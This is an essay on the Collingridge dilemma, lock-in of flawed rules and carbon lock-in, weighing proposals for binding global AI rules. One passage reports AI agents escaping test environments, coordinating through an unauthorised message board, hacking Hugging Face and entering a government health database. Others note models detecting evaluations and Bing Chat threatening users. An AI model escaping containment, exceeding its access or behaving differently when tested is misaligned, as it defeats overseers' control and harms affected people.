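# Premature Global AI Rules, Lock-in of Flawed Standards and the Collingridge Dilemma

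## The dilemma and the international rules now proposed for AI

The Collingridge dilemma in technology policy is that when a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology has become difficult and expensive to change. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma applies directly to artificial intelligence, where governments are debating international rules for systems that change from month to month.

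If governments write binding international rules for AI in 2026, they may adopt the wrong danger threshold or safety test and then struggle to change it because too many countries must agree. If they wait for firm evidence, companies and public services may come to depend on AI too heavily for anyone to steer it. The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for this choice between acting on thin evidence and remaining exposed to harm while waiting.

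### Missing knowledge and missing power

Collingridge's dilemma consists of two problems that need different remedies. In a technology's early years, as he put it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Research and foresight can reduce that lack of knowledge. Once the consequences are apparent, the problem is a lack of power to change the technology, which further information does not solve. By then, investors, suppliers and users have built up investments, habits and interests around the technology that make it hard to change, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

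Most discussion of the dilemma focuses on the problem of knowledge. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reviewed how later writers have used Collingridge's work, especially in "responsible innovation", a field that tries to involve the public early in decisions about research. They found that these writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the argument around it.

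Collingridge saw obstacles to controlling a technology besides entrenchment. Competition between firms or states can lead every rival to perfect the same design, leaving nobody to explore an alternative. Experts with a stake in an established technology tend to shield it from criticism, particularly where outsiders cannot scrutinise their work.

### The remedy that usually goes missing

Collingridge concluded from the dilemma that decision-makers who cannot foresee the consequences of a choice should prefer options they can easily correct once they discover a mistake. He did not conclude that governments should regulate early, before they lose the power to do so, though the dilemma alone might suggest it.

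Collingridge defined the *control cost* of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little investment. He called a decision *insensitive to error* when people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and when the mistaken choice turns out nearly as well as the correct one would have.

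Collingridge therefore advised planners to keep several technical options open so that nobody depends on a single one, and to prefer many small units to a few very large ones, even if this meant losing some economies of scale. He also wanted them to keep looking for errors through public debate after making a decision, for as long as any disagreement remained.

Most of Collingridge's cases were large projects: system-built high-rise housing, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. From these he identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs. Such a project may run cheaply if the planners were right. If they were wrong, Genus and Stirling explain, society is slow to respond and control costs are high.

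Collingridge used energy planning to show how an error can go unnoticed. Planners forecast high growth in demand, just in case, and build supply to match. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Expanding the old system always seems safer within it, because planners consider the consequences of a shortage but overlook those of building too much.

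The remedy has gaps. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how the people decision-makers usually leave out would gain real influence over them. Trial and error also assumes that people survive the error and can still act on what they learn. Collingridge answered that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. For anyone who thinks advanced AI could escape human control, that demanding standard points towards much more caution than "trial and error" suggests.

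### Rules entrench as well

The dilemma also applies to rules. A regulator has to set a limit without knowing enough, and once the limit exists, some groups gain an interest in keeping it. Laboratories sell the approved test, lawyers learn the definitions, and firms that have already paid to comply have reason to resist a change that would help newcomers.

Collingridge's own material includes the case of Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. Kehoe dominated the field so thoroughly that his findings came to determine a threshold for safe exposure that was wrong. Genus and Stirling report this "Kehoe problem" as an example of what happens when a few experts control a research agenda. It is equally an example of a mistaken number becoming part of a rule.

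Lock-in occurs when a technology or rule persists although people know of a better alternative, because switching is too expensive or difficult. For rules, the counterpart of Collingridge's control cost is the *revision cost*, the time, money and political agreement needed to change a rule once it is in force. A detailed treaty shows several of his warning signs: negotiation can take years, a single text covers every party, and compliance may require dedicated laboratories and inspectors.

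The risk of an early rule depends on how quickly governments can revise it as well as on when they adopt it, so an early treaty is not necessarily a mistake. An early rule that governments can revise in a year is much less risky than one that takes them fifteen years to revise, and it may also be less risky than having no rule while the technology becomes entrenched.

### What makes an international rule binding

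A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Negotiators settle the text and governments sign it, but for most major treaties signing only signals an intention to join. The obligation begins when a state ratifies the treaty, formally confirming its consent, usually after its parliament has approved. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve. Many treaties also take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them, and a country that doesn't join is not bound by them.

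A binding rule is one that somebody has a legal duty to follow. Treaties place that duty on states. Domestic and European Union law can place it directly on companies, as the EU's AI Act does for firms that sell in the EU market. A voluntary standard creates no legal duty, and firms follow it because it is useful, customers insist on it or refusing would look bad. Joint declarations by heads of government usually have no legal force either, though they can help lead to a treaty.

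Security Council decisions offer one shortcut to global rules, because under the UN Charter they bind every UN member without ratification. But each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

### What is on the table in December 2026

AI has quickly become central to diplomacy. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yet none of the main proposals for international AI rules is currently a treaty that states could ratify.

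The most developed text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) from the President of the Republic of Finland, a short statement that Finland and Norway led. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. The first 22 signatories, on 21 September, represented 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. They want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts, and governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds".

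AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the statement as a demand for binding safety measures, but the text is weaker than that. The word "mandatory" appears once, in the request about companies' own protocols, and the signatories ask only that the institution be explored. The statement therefore binds nobody. It also names no threshold, so the choice that might prove hardest to undo is still open. The statement remained open to new endorsements, and Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries by 25 September, not including the United States or China.

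Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has raised with other leaders the idea of a "technology stability" board to regulate AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses UN council*, 2026). The board does not yet exist, and on 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still arguing that governments need to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

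The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, a body of financial authorities that Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board's recommendations have no legal force, and its members carry them out through national rules. If Canada intends the same model, an AI board would bind nobody directly, but it could correct its recommendations without new ratifications.

**Britain's Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the UN Security Council in September that Britain would use the presidency to seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council ...*). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control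 of AI*). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 cannot make law, and its leaders' declarations are political commitments, so a compact in the usual G20 form would not be legally binding. The United States and China are both members, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) treats their support as a condition of success. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). This order puts the slower process first and delays a law that Britain could pass and amend by itself.

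The European Union (EU) wants a global AI pact and is pursuing it through the G20, the UN and the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed the effort in November, after the US midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Officials hope that a weakened President Trump will make agreement more likely, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects it to take time. The EU's AI Act already binds companies in the EU market, with penalties up to fines and removal from the market, but it does not bind other governments.

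In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework for managing AI risks that would include all countries, and asked them to develop it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Such a framework could take many legal forms. One of the more binding is Singapore's idea of a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements.

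China may not oppose these proposals, even though it is absent from the Finnish and Norwegian call. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. The United States has accepted a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's list of September developments.

### Who thinks binding rules are premature

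The US government has rejected global rules for AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In a September speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump dismissed plans for international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", The Canadian Press reported. He also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A day after Trump's speech, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that fears of losing control over AI did not justify a pause or a "new global governance structure", according to Borenstein and Peltz.

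The officials object to international authority over AI and to treating AI mainly as a danger. Little of their argument is strictly about timing. Better evidence about where to set a threshold would not resolve either objection, so there is no reason to expect their opposition to fade as the science improves.

The argument from ignorance comes more clearly from writers such as Adam Thierer, a US policy analyst. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer links the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Larry Downes had argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while legal and social systems change in small steps. Thierer distrusts the solution he sees as implicit in the Collingridge dilemma, "preemptive control of new technologies while they are still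 young and more manageable".

The broader objection is to the precautionary principle, which Thierer takes to mean that society should not embrace an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. Kevin Kelly argues in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that this test is biased against anything new. The philosopher Max More says the principle is "very good for one thing", namely stopping technological progress.

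These critics have chosen the strongest version of the principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. That wording permits early action without demanding proof of safety. Thierer's summary also fits Collingridge poorly. Collingridge recommended small steps and quick correction, which is fairly close to the freedom to experiment that Thierer defends in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). They differ over technologies that arrive only in large, hard-to-reverse steps, which Collingridge wanted societies to avoid.

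A narrower version of the objection still holds. Anyone drafting a binding AI rule in 2026 has to specify what it covers, perhaps with a threshold of computing power or a list of dangerous capabilities, and the technology may have changed before enough states ratify the rule.

### Who wants rules now

Guterres, Miliband and the heads of two leading AI companies are among those who want international safeguards soon. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both told the Security Council in September that countries have to set safeguards. Borenstein and Peltz reported that Amodei asked states to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. The Council could in principle make such demands binding, but the United States would almost certainly vote against them, judging by Kratsios's answer at the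 same meeting.

The advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders to fully enforce the AI Act, which is already binding, and to back Canada's board. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they warn that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what AI companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

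Recent incidents have strengthened this side. A UN scientific panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation gives both incidents as background to the Security Council's meeting. The incidents make it hard to argue that the harms are still hypothetical, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular threshold or test. Most advocates have so far asked for testing, verification and an institution without proposing a specific number.

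## How a technology becomes hard to change: carbon lock-in

A technology usually starts to become entrenched before anyone lobbies for it. Many technologies become better or cheaper as more people adopt them, so each new buyer has a stronger reason than the last to choose the one already ahead. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. The world's dependence on fossil fuels is probably the largest example.

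*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) draws on four sources of increasing returns from the economics literature. Larger production runs spread fixed costs over more units. Engineers and workers learn from experience. Buyers and producers grow more confident that the technology is good and will last. Some technologies form networks, such as roads and telephones, that become more valuable to each user as they grow.

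Investment in related industries strengthens all four. Cars needed petrol, glass, rubber, asphalt and service stations, and the firms that supplied them bought equipment whose value depended on people continuing to drive. Someone with a better engine would then have had to persuade several industries to change at once.

### A small version of Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the best-known model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each buyer chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Nobody owns either technology, and a buyer's payoff doesn't depend on what later buyers do.

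Suppose that a buyer's favourite starts out worth 10 points and the other technology 5, and that every earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. Three buyers who prefer A happen to arrive first, followed by three who prefer B:

| Buyer | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A |
| 2 | A | 12 | 5 | A |
| 3 | A | 14 | 5 | A |
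| 4 | B | 11 | 10 | A |
| 5 | B | 13 | 10 | A |
| 6 | B | 15 | 10 | A |

The fourth buyer prefers B but buys A, because three earlier adopters have made A worth more. If the three people who prefer B had arrived first, all six would have bought B.

In this example, the first technology to lead by three purchases wins permanently. Until then, each purchase is equally likely to go to A or B, like a coin toss. Both start with an even chance of winning. A lead of one purchase raises A's chance to two in three, and a lead of two raises it to five in six. On average, the contest ends after nine purchases.

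Lock-in takes longer when each adopter adds less to a technology's value. In the economic historian Douglas Puffert's version of Arthur's numbers, in *Path Dependence*, buyers initially value their favourite technology only 2 points above the other, but each adopter adds just a tenth of a point. One technology then needs a lead of more than 20 adopters to lock in, which takes over 400 purchases on average.

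In the model, intervening later also requires a larger subsidy. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would be enough to persuade the fourth buyer to choose B. Once ten people have bought A and nobody has bought B, A is worth 25 points to a buyer who naturally prefers B, and the subsidy has to exceed 15. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur warned that small subsidies will not bring back an excluded technology, while large ones can drive out the dominant one.

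Arthur also considered a case where one technology is better for everyone. Technology A is worth 10 points at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. The first buyer sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because B never gets the adopters it needs to improve. After 90 purchases A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 if those buyers had chosen it.

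The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often make this mistake. As Puffert recounts, they argued in 1995 that anyone who owned B could sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money later. If nobody finds that worthwhile, switching may cost more than it is worth. They had already disputed the most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard, citing ergonomic studies that found its rival, the Dvorak layout, had an advantage of at most 2 to 6 percent.

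Puffert replies that the owner of B would have to know the later payoffs in advance, and with a new technology people rarely do. The objection is also weaker for pollution, because much of the damage from burning coal falls on people who neither buy nor sell it. Without a tax or a rule, the supplier of a cleaner fuel can't charge those people for preventing the damage.

Arthur pointed out that two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the gains from experience run out. Increasing returns therefore don't always lead to lock-in, and a regulator would need to know how strong they are before assuming that it has little time to act.

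### How institutions come to defend the winner

According to Unruh, the petrol engine was the least promising way to power a vehicle in 1885, being noisier, dirtier, more complicated and more dangerous than steam or electricity. But petrol was very cheap because it was a hazardous by-product of making kerosene. Chance also helped when towns closed the horse troughs where steam cars took on water, and when a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race led the manufacturer Ransom Olds to switch to petrol. Mass production then lowered prices and improved performance.

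Organisations then formed around the car. Technical schools trained mechanics, universities opened departments of highway engineering, and car workers formed a union. In the United States, trade associations for cement, rubber and paving bricks joined motorists in lobbying for roads. New roads encouraged driving, and fuel taxes paid for more roads.

Electricity grew much as Collingridge's hedging circle describes, and larger systems also made each unit of power cheaper, which raised demand further. Unruh adds that officials who might lose their jobs after a blackout have good reason to favour equipment they already know. Funding also tends to stay with the established design, because firms reinvest their own profits and banks prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repaying.

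Unruh called such a combination of technologies, firms and public bodies a "techno-institutional complex". He called its fossil-fuel form *carbon lock-in*, and argued that it explains why governments were still subsidising fossil fuels by an estimated $200 billion a year in the late 1990s. He did not think it was permanent. Electric light replaced gas, and transistors replaced vacuum tubes, despite people's investment in the older technologies.

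Unruh's account is a narrative that he did not test with a formal model. Its weakest point is the claim that better alternatives already existed in 2000. Engineering studies had found many ways to cut emissions while saving money, but economists who modeled the whole economy suspected that those studies had overlooked costs. If the economists were right, some of what looked like lock-in was just the price of cleaner energy at the time.

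### Emissions that existing plants commit the world to

Researchers can quantify the physical part of carbon lock-in by listing the power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings that burn fossil fuels, estimating how many more years each will operate, and adding up the carbon dioxide they will emit. In 2010 Steven Davis and colleagues estimated the total at roughly 500 billion tonnes.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues, including Davis, repeated the exercise for energy infrastructure operating in 2018 in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019). They assumed that equipment would last as long as it had in the past (40 years for a power station and 15 for a car) and be used as heavily as before. Its future emissions would total 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Power stations proposed or under construction would add 188 billion, making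 846 billion.

They compared this with the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. In 2018, the budget for an even chance or better of staying below 1.5 °C was 420 to 580 billion tonnes, which emissions from existing equipment alone would exceed. The budget for 2 °C was 1,170 to 1,500 billion tonnes.

Emissions that are "committed" in this sense can still be avoided. If owners closed plants after 20 years and ran them much less, the total for existing equipment would fall to about 226 billion tonnes, while with 60-year lifetimes and heavy use it would reach 1,479 billion. Five extra years of operation add 70 to 100 billion tonnes. The estimates therefore measure how much of the equipment's expected use people would have to give up, which governments can choose to require.

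### What delay cost

According to *Assessing carbon lock-in*, investing in such long-lived assets narrows later choices and makes climate goals more expensive to reach. Figures from Tong and colleagues give a rough estimate of part of that expense. Power stations and industrial plants account for 519 billion of the 658 billion tonnes of future emissions, but for only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion that all the equipment is worth, or about $10 of equipment per tonne.

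To bring existing equipment within the 1.5 °C carbon budget, its owners would have had to avoid emitting between 78 and 238 billion tonnes of CO2. At $10 a tonne, they would have written off roughly $0.8 trillion to $2.3 trillion of working plant, not including the cost of replacements. Governments could have avoided the write-off by acting before companies built the plants, although they would have paid more for wind and solar power at the time.

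Delay also made the necessary cuts steeper. Tong and colleagues calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 13 percent a year to meet the 1.5 °C target. Even if the world had stopped building anything that burns fossil fuels and had used existing equipment for its normal life, emissions would have fallen by only about 10 percent a year.

These rates depend on estimates of the carbon budget as well as on how long cuts are delayed. In 2013 researchers put the cut needed for 2 °C at roughly 6 percent a year. Tong and colleagues later got about 5 percent, despite the further delay, because they used newer carbon budgets.

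Delay may already have put the stricter target of 1.5 °C out of reach. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the Global Carbon Project's 2025 study, said that staying below 1.5 °C was "no longer plausible" (E&E News, *1.5 degrees 'no longer plausible' as global emissions hit record*, 2025). Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, expect the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of meeting the target to run out by 2029.

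### Does the climate case support governing early?

The argument for governing technologies early follows fairly directly from Arthur's model. A small push can change the outcome while technologies are still competing, but a much larger one is needed once one of them dominates. A government that suspects serious harm should therefore act while a small push is enough, even if the evidence is thin.

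Climate change supports this argument less well than it appears to, because governments had good evidence long before they took strong action. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes that scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century. Two or three decades before climate change became a political issue, they confirmed that the effect could be large. Parson attributes most of the later "controversy" to interests that opposed controls.

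The age of the world's power stations supports the same conclusion. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, reported that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate. Yet 49 percent of the fossil-fuel generating capacity that Tong and colleagues counted in 2018 had started operating after 2004. In China the share was 79 percent. Ignorance of climate change can't explain this construction. Some of it reflects the fossil-fuel industry's influence, and much of it reflects governments that wanted electricity for fast-growing economies and got it from coal. More climate research would not have removed either cause.

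In Collingridge's terms, the failure of recent decades was mostly a problem of power. Waiting for evidence was not the main mistake, since governments did too little with the evidence once it arrived.

Probably no one could have acted early enough to prevent the lock-in altogether, either. Petrol, steam and electric cars were competing around 1900, when governments had almost no climate reason to choose between them. Even a good rule written then would more likely have dealt with noise, fumes and fire than with climate change, the harm that later mattered most.

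One real benefit of waiting was that solar panels and batteries became far cheaper. By 2025 solar and wind supplied more than 17 percent of the world's electricity (Mongabay, *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says*, 2025). In 2026 solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand, and fossil emissions should fall by 0.4 percent, to 38.2 billion tonnes (Global Carbon Project, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, 2026). The Iran conflict caused part of the fall by reducing oil use, and according to the project, clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline.

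A government that had waited until 2026 to replace its coal plants would thus have cheaper replacements. Prices fell as manufacturers learned from making more panels and batteries, which required customers who would buy while the products were still expensive. The same increasing returns that had entrenched fossil fuels were now helping their rivals. Countries that waited benefited from what others had spent, and would have gained much less if every country had waited.

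### Where regulators have managed anyway

Climate change is a single case, and an unusually hard one. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental, health and safety regulation, mainly in the United States and other industrial democracies, to see how often Collingridge's dilemma had prevented control. He found that regulators had handled three kinds of risk fairly well and had much more trouble with three others.

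| Kind of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Handled fairly well* | | | |
| New technology, familiar hazard | Pollution from cars and factories | Good, because the pollutants and their effects are familiar | Late, but it catches up |
| Complex systems with built-in precautions | Nuclear power, airlines | Weak on rare disasters | Strong, with few operators and several layers of safeguards |
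| Extreme risks from research | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Very weak | Strong, because funders can stop the work |
| *Harder to handle* | | | |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | Smog, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer | Arrives after use is widespread | Established industries resist |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Weak until people adapt to the technology | Users are dispersed, and limits may restrict their freedom |
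| Weakly defined technologies | Artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, nanotechnology | Weak, because one name covers many different risks | Rules miss their target or are easy to evade |

Parson concludes that the dilemma is real but not disabling. Knowledge and control vary separately from one risk to another, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a new engine may be poorly understood while the pollutants in its exhaust are well understood. Regulators can limit those pollutants without fully understanding the engine.

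Nuclear power is his most striking example, because Collingridge considered it the clearest case of the dilemma. Engineers could not calculate every path to a serious accident, but they could add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards, with an estimated 4,000 eventual deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal power caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 alone.

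However, a good safety record is little evidence of whether a society could still change course, which was Collingridge's other concern. A country can operate its reactors very safely even if it chose the wrong design. Unruh lists the light-water reactor, now the usual design for nuclear plants, among the technologies that economists have cited as inferior designs that became dominant.

Parson acknowledges limits to the successes. Pollution controls typically arrived after the damage had begun, which is tolerable only if nature recovers. A few decades without a catastrophe cannot prove that the risk of a very rare one is under control. He also accepts that the scientists who assessed the risks of early genetic engineering and particle colliders may have been lucky, since nobody could estimate those risks with any confidence.

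The three harder kinds of risk are hard for different reasons. When scientists discover a new mechanism of harm, such as the effect of certain refrigerants on the ozone layer, they first have to convince one another, and firms already selling the product have a strong incentive to prolong the argument. Parson therefore expects a new kind of harm to cause more delay than a new kind of technology. He thinks climate change doesn't quite belong in this group because scientists had known about the mechanism long before the political fight began.

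Harm that depends on how people respond to a technology is also difficult to regulate, because regulators have to influence what millions of people do with a product. Such use is harder to monitor than a factory, and regulating it is more likely to provoke objections about personal liberty. Drivers who buy more efficient cars, for example, tend to drive further, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel savings. With smartphones or genetic enhancement, people's responses can matter more than the technology itself.

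Parson treats diffuse, weakly defined capabilities, including artificial intelligence, as an extreme version of that problem. People use a single name for many activities with different risks, and argue about whether to permit or restrict all of them. A broad rule restricts harmless uses, but developers can avoid a narrow one with a small technical change. Researchers did this when legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research with clumsy, fixed definitions.

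Parson advises against waiting for such technologies to become clearer. If the possible harm is serious, he would have governments intervene early, perhaps even in research, and accept that they will sometimes control too much. Because they would be acting on weak knowledge, they must also be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learn. He would give technical agencies more authority to do this, including some power to decide what the rules cover. He acknowledges the drawback that unelected experts would make choices that now belong to legislatures.

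## What waiting for evidence costs in the case of AI

Governments had good evidence about climate change decades before they did much about it. With AI, some of the evidence does not exist yet, and by the time researchers collect it, companies may have replaced the systems it describes. This delay creates the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that policymakers who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones.

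Collingridge worried mostly about what people build around a technology while they wait to regulate it. Bengio and colleagues use entrenchment to describe what can happen to the rules, and the danger they see in waiting is that people will be harmed in the meantime. If a government waits, people could be harmed and the technology could also become harder to change. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and don't say whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late.

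Some evidence can only come from ordinary use. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and the leading companies have stronger systems in-house than those outsiders can examine. A regulator who acts only after seeing harm in everyday use therefore leaves the public exposed to that harm in the meantime.

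Better evidence alone would not be enough, either. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a product may fall on people who never bought it. Bengio and colleagues expect such problems to persist even when evidence is available, as they did with coal.

### How far AI is already entrenched

Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems, using evidence from before December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) put the number of people who do not use generative AI at 6.8 billion, which leaves roughly 1.5 billion users out of about 8.3 billion people. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be used to work out how fast use is growing. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much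 of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent.

These counts are a poor guide to how hard it would be to change course. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can stop tomorrow, but a hospital that has reorganised its records around a model can't. Bengio and colleagues think people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor strongly disagree that adoption has been rapid. They put more weight on how slowly organisations change their products and working practices. If they are right, AI is less entrenched than the number of users suggests.

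Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Owners of data centres have the same reason to resist restrictions as owners of power stations, but their equipment is more adaptable than a coal plant, because chips bought for one model can usually run a safer one. A rule about testing would therefore waste little of their investment. A rule against training larger models would cost them much more, though they could still use the chips to run existing models.

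Dependence on particular models is harder to measure. Applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China. A fault in one of these models can spread to every product built on it, and repairing the model after release disrupts the businesses that use it. Changing suppliers may not remove the fault, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Still, a firm can replace a model if it has enough time and money.

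Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, nobody can recall them. Anyone who downloads them can run, copy and alter the model. A hosting platform can delete its own copy, which will stop many casual users, but a determined user can get another copy elsewhere and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can release a fix but can't make anyone install it.

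This permanence gives regulators a rough deadline. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models, meaning those with published weights, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, somebody may therefore publish a model with the same ability within a year. Major legislation typically takes longer, and a treaty would almost certainly take longer still.

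Publishing weights does lasting damage only if the model can do something dangerous that defenders cannot learn to handle. Many open-weight models pose no such danger, and they let researchers and poorer countries use AI they could not afford to build. But the risk can build up over many releases that each add a little. Some of the best protection is also possible only before release. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, removing harmful material from the training data prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than adding defences afterwards.

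Government capacity also takes time to build. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing for AI as important as the industrial revolution, assumes that the necessary institutions will take years to create. If so, a government that begins hiring evaluators when the evidence becomes conclusive will be late even if its parliament acts immediately.

### When the regulated companies produce the evidence

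Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence is a poor way to get it. They were responding to politicians, investors and academics who wanted firm evidence before governments committed to strong rules. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

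Much of the relevant evidence comes from the companies that new rules would bind. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other researchers could have learned from one. That year, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Many academics also depend on the industry. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

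Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Unless the law requires companies to record dangers, a company that records them takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't.

Even honest researchers find some harms much easier to study than others. It is easier to test whether a model insults a particular group than to measure subtle bias in how it describes people. An unprecedented disaster leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those flights were part of why engineers neglected the warnings.

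A high standard of proof favours inaction when evidence is missing, so the companies best able to supply that evidence often gain by withholding it. Casper and colleagues find the same pattern in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where companies and their allies called for more research long after there was good reason to act.

These examples are a biased sample, because the harm turned out to be real in all of them and people remember such cases better than false alarms. A financial interest also doesn't make someone wrong. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* because five of its seventeen authors did not disclose their business affiliations, but acknowledge in a footnote that the article calls for a registry and incident reporting, two measures they also support.

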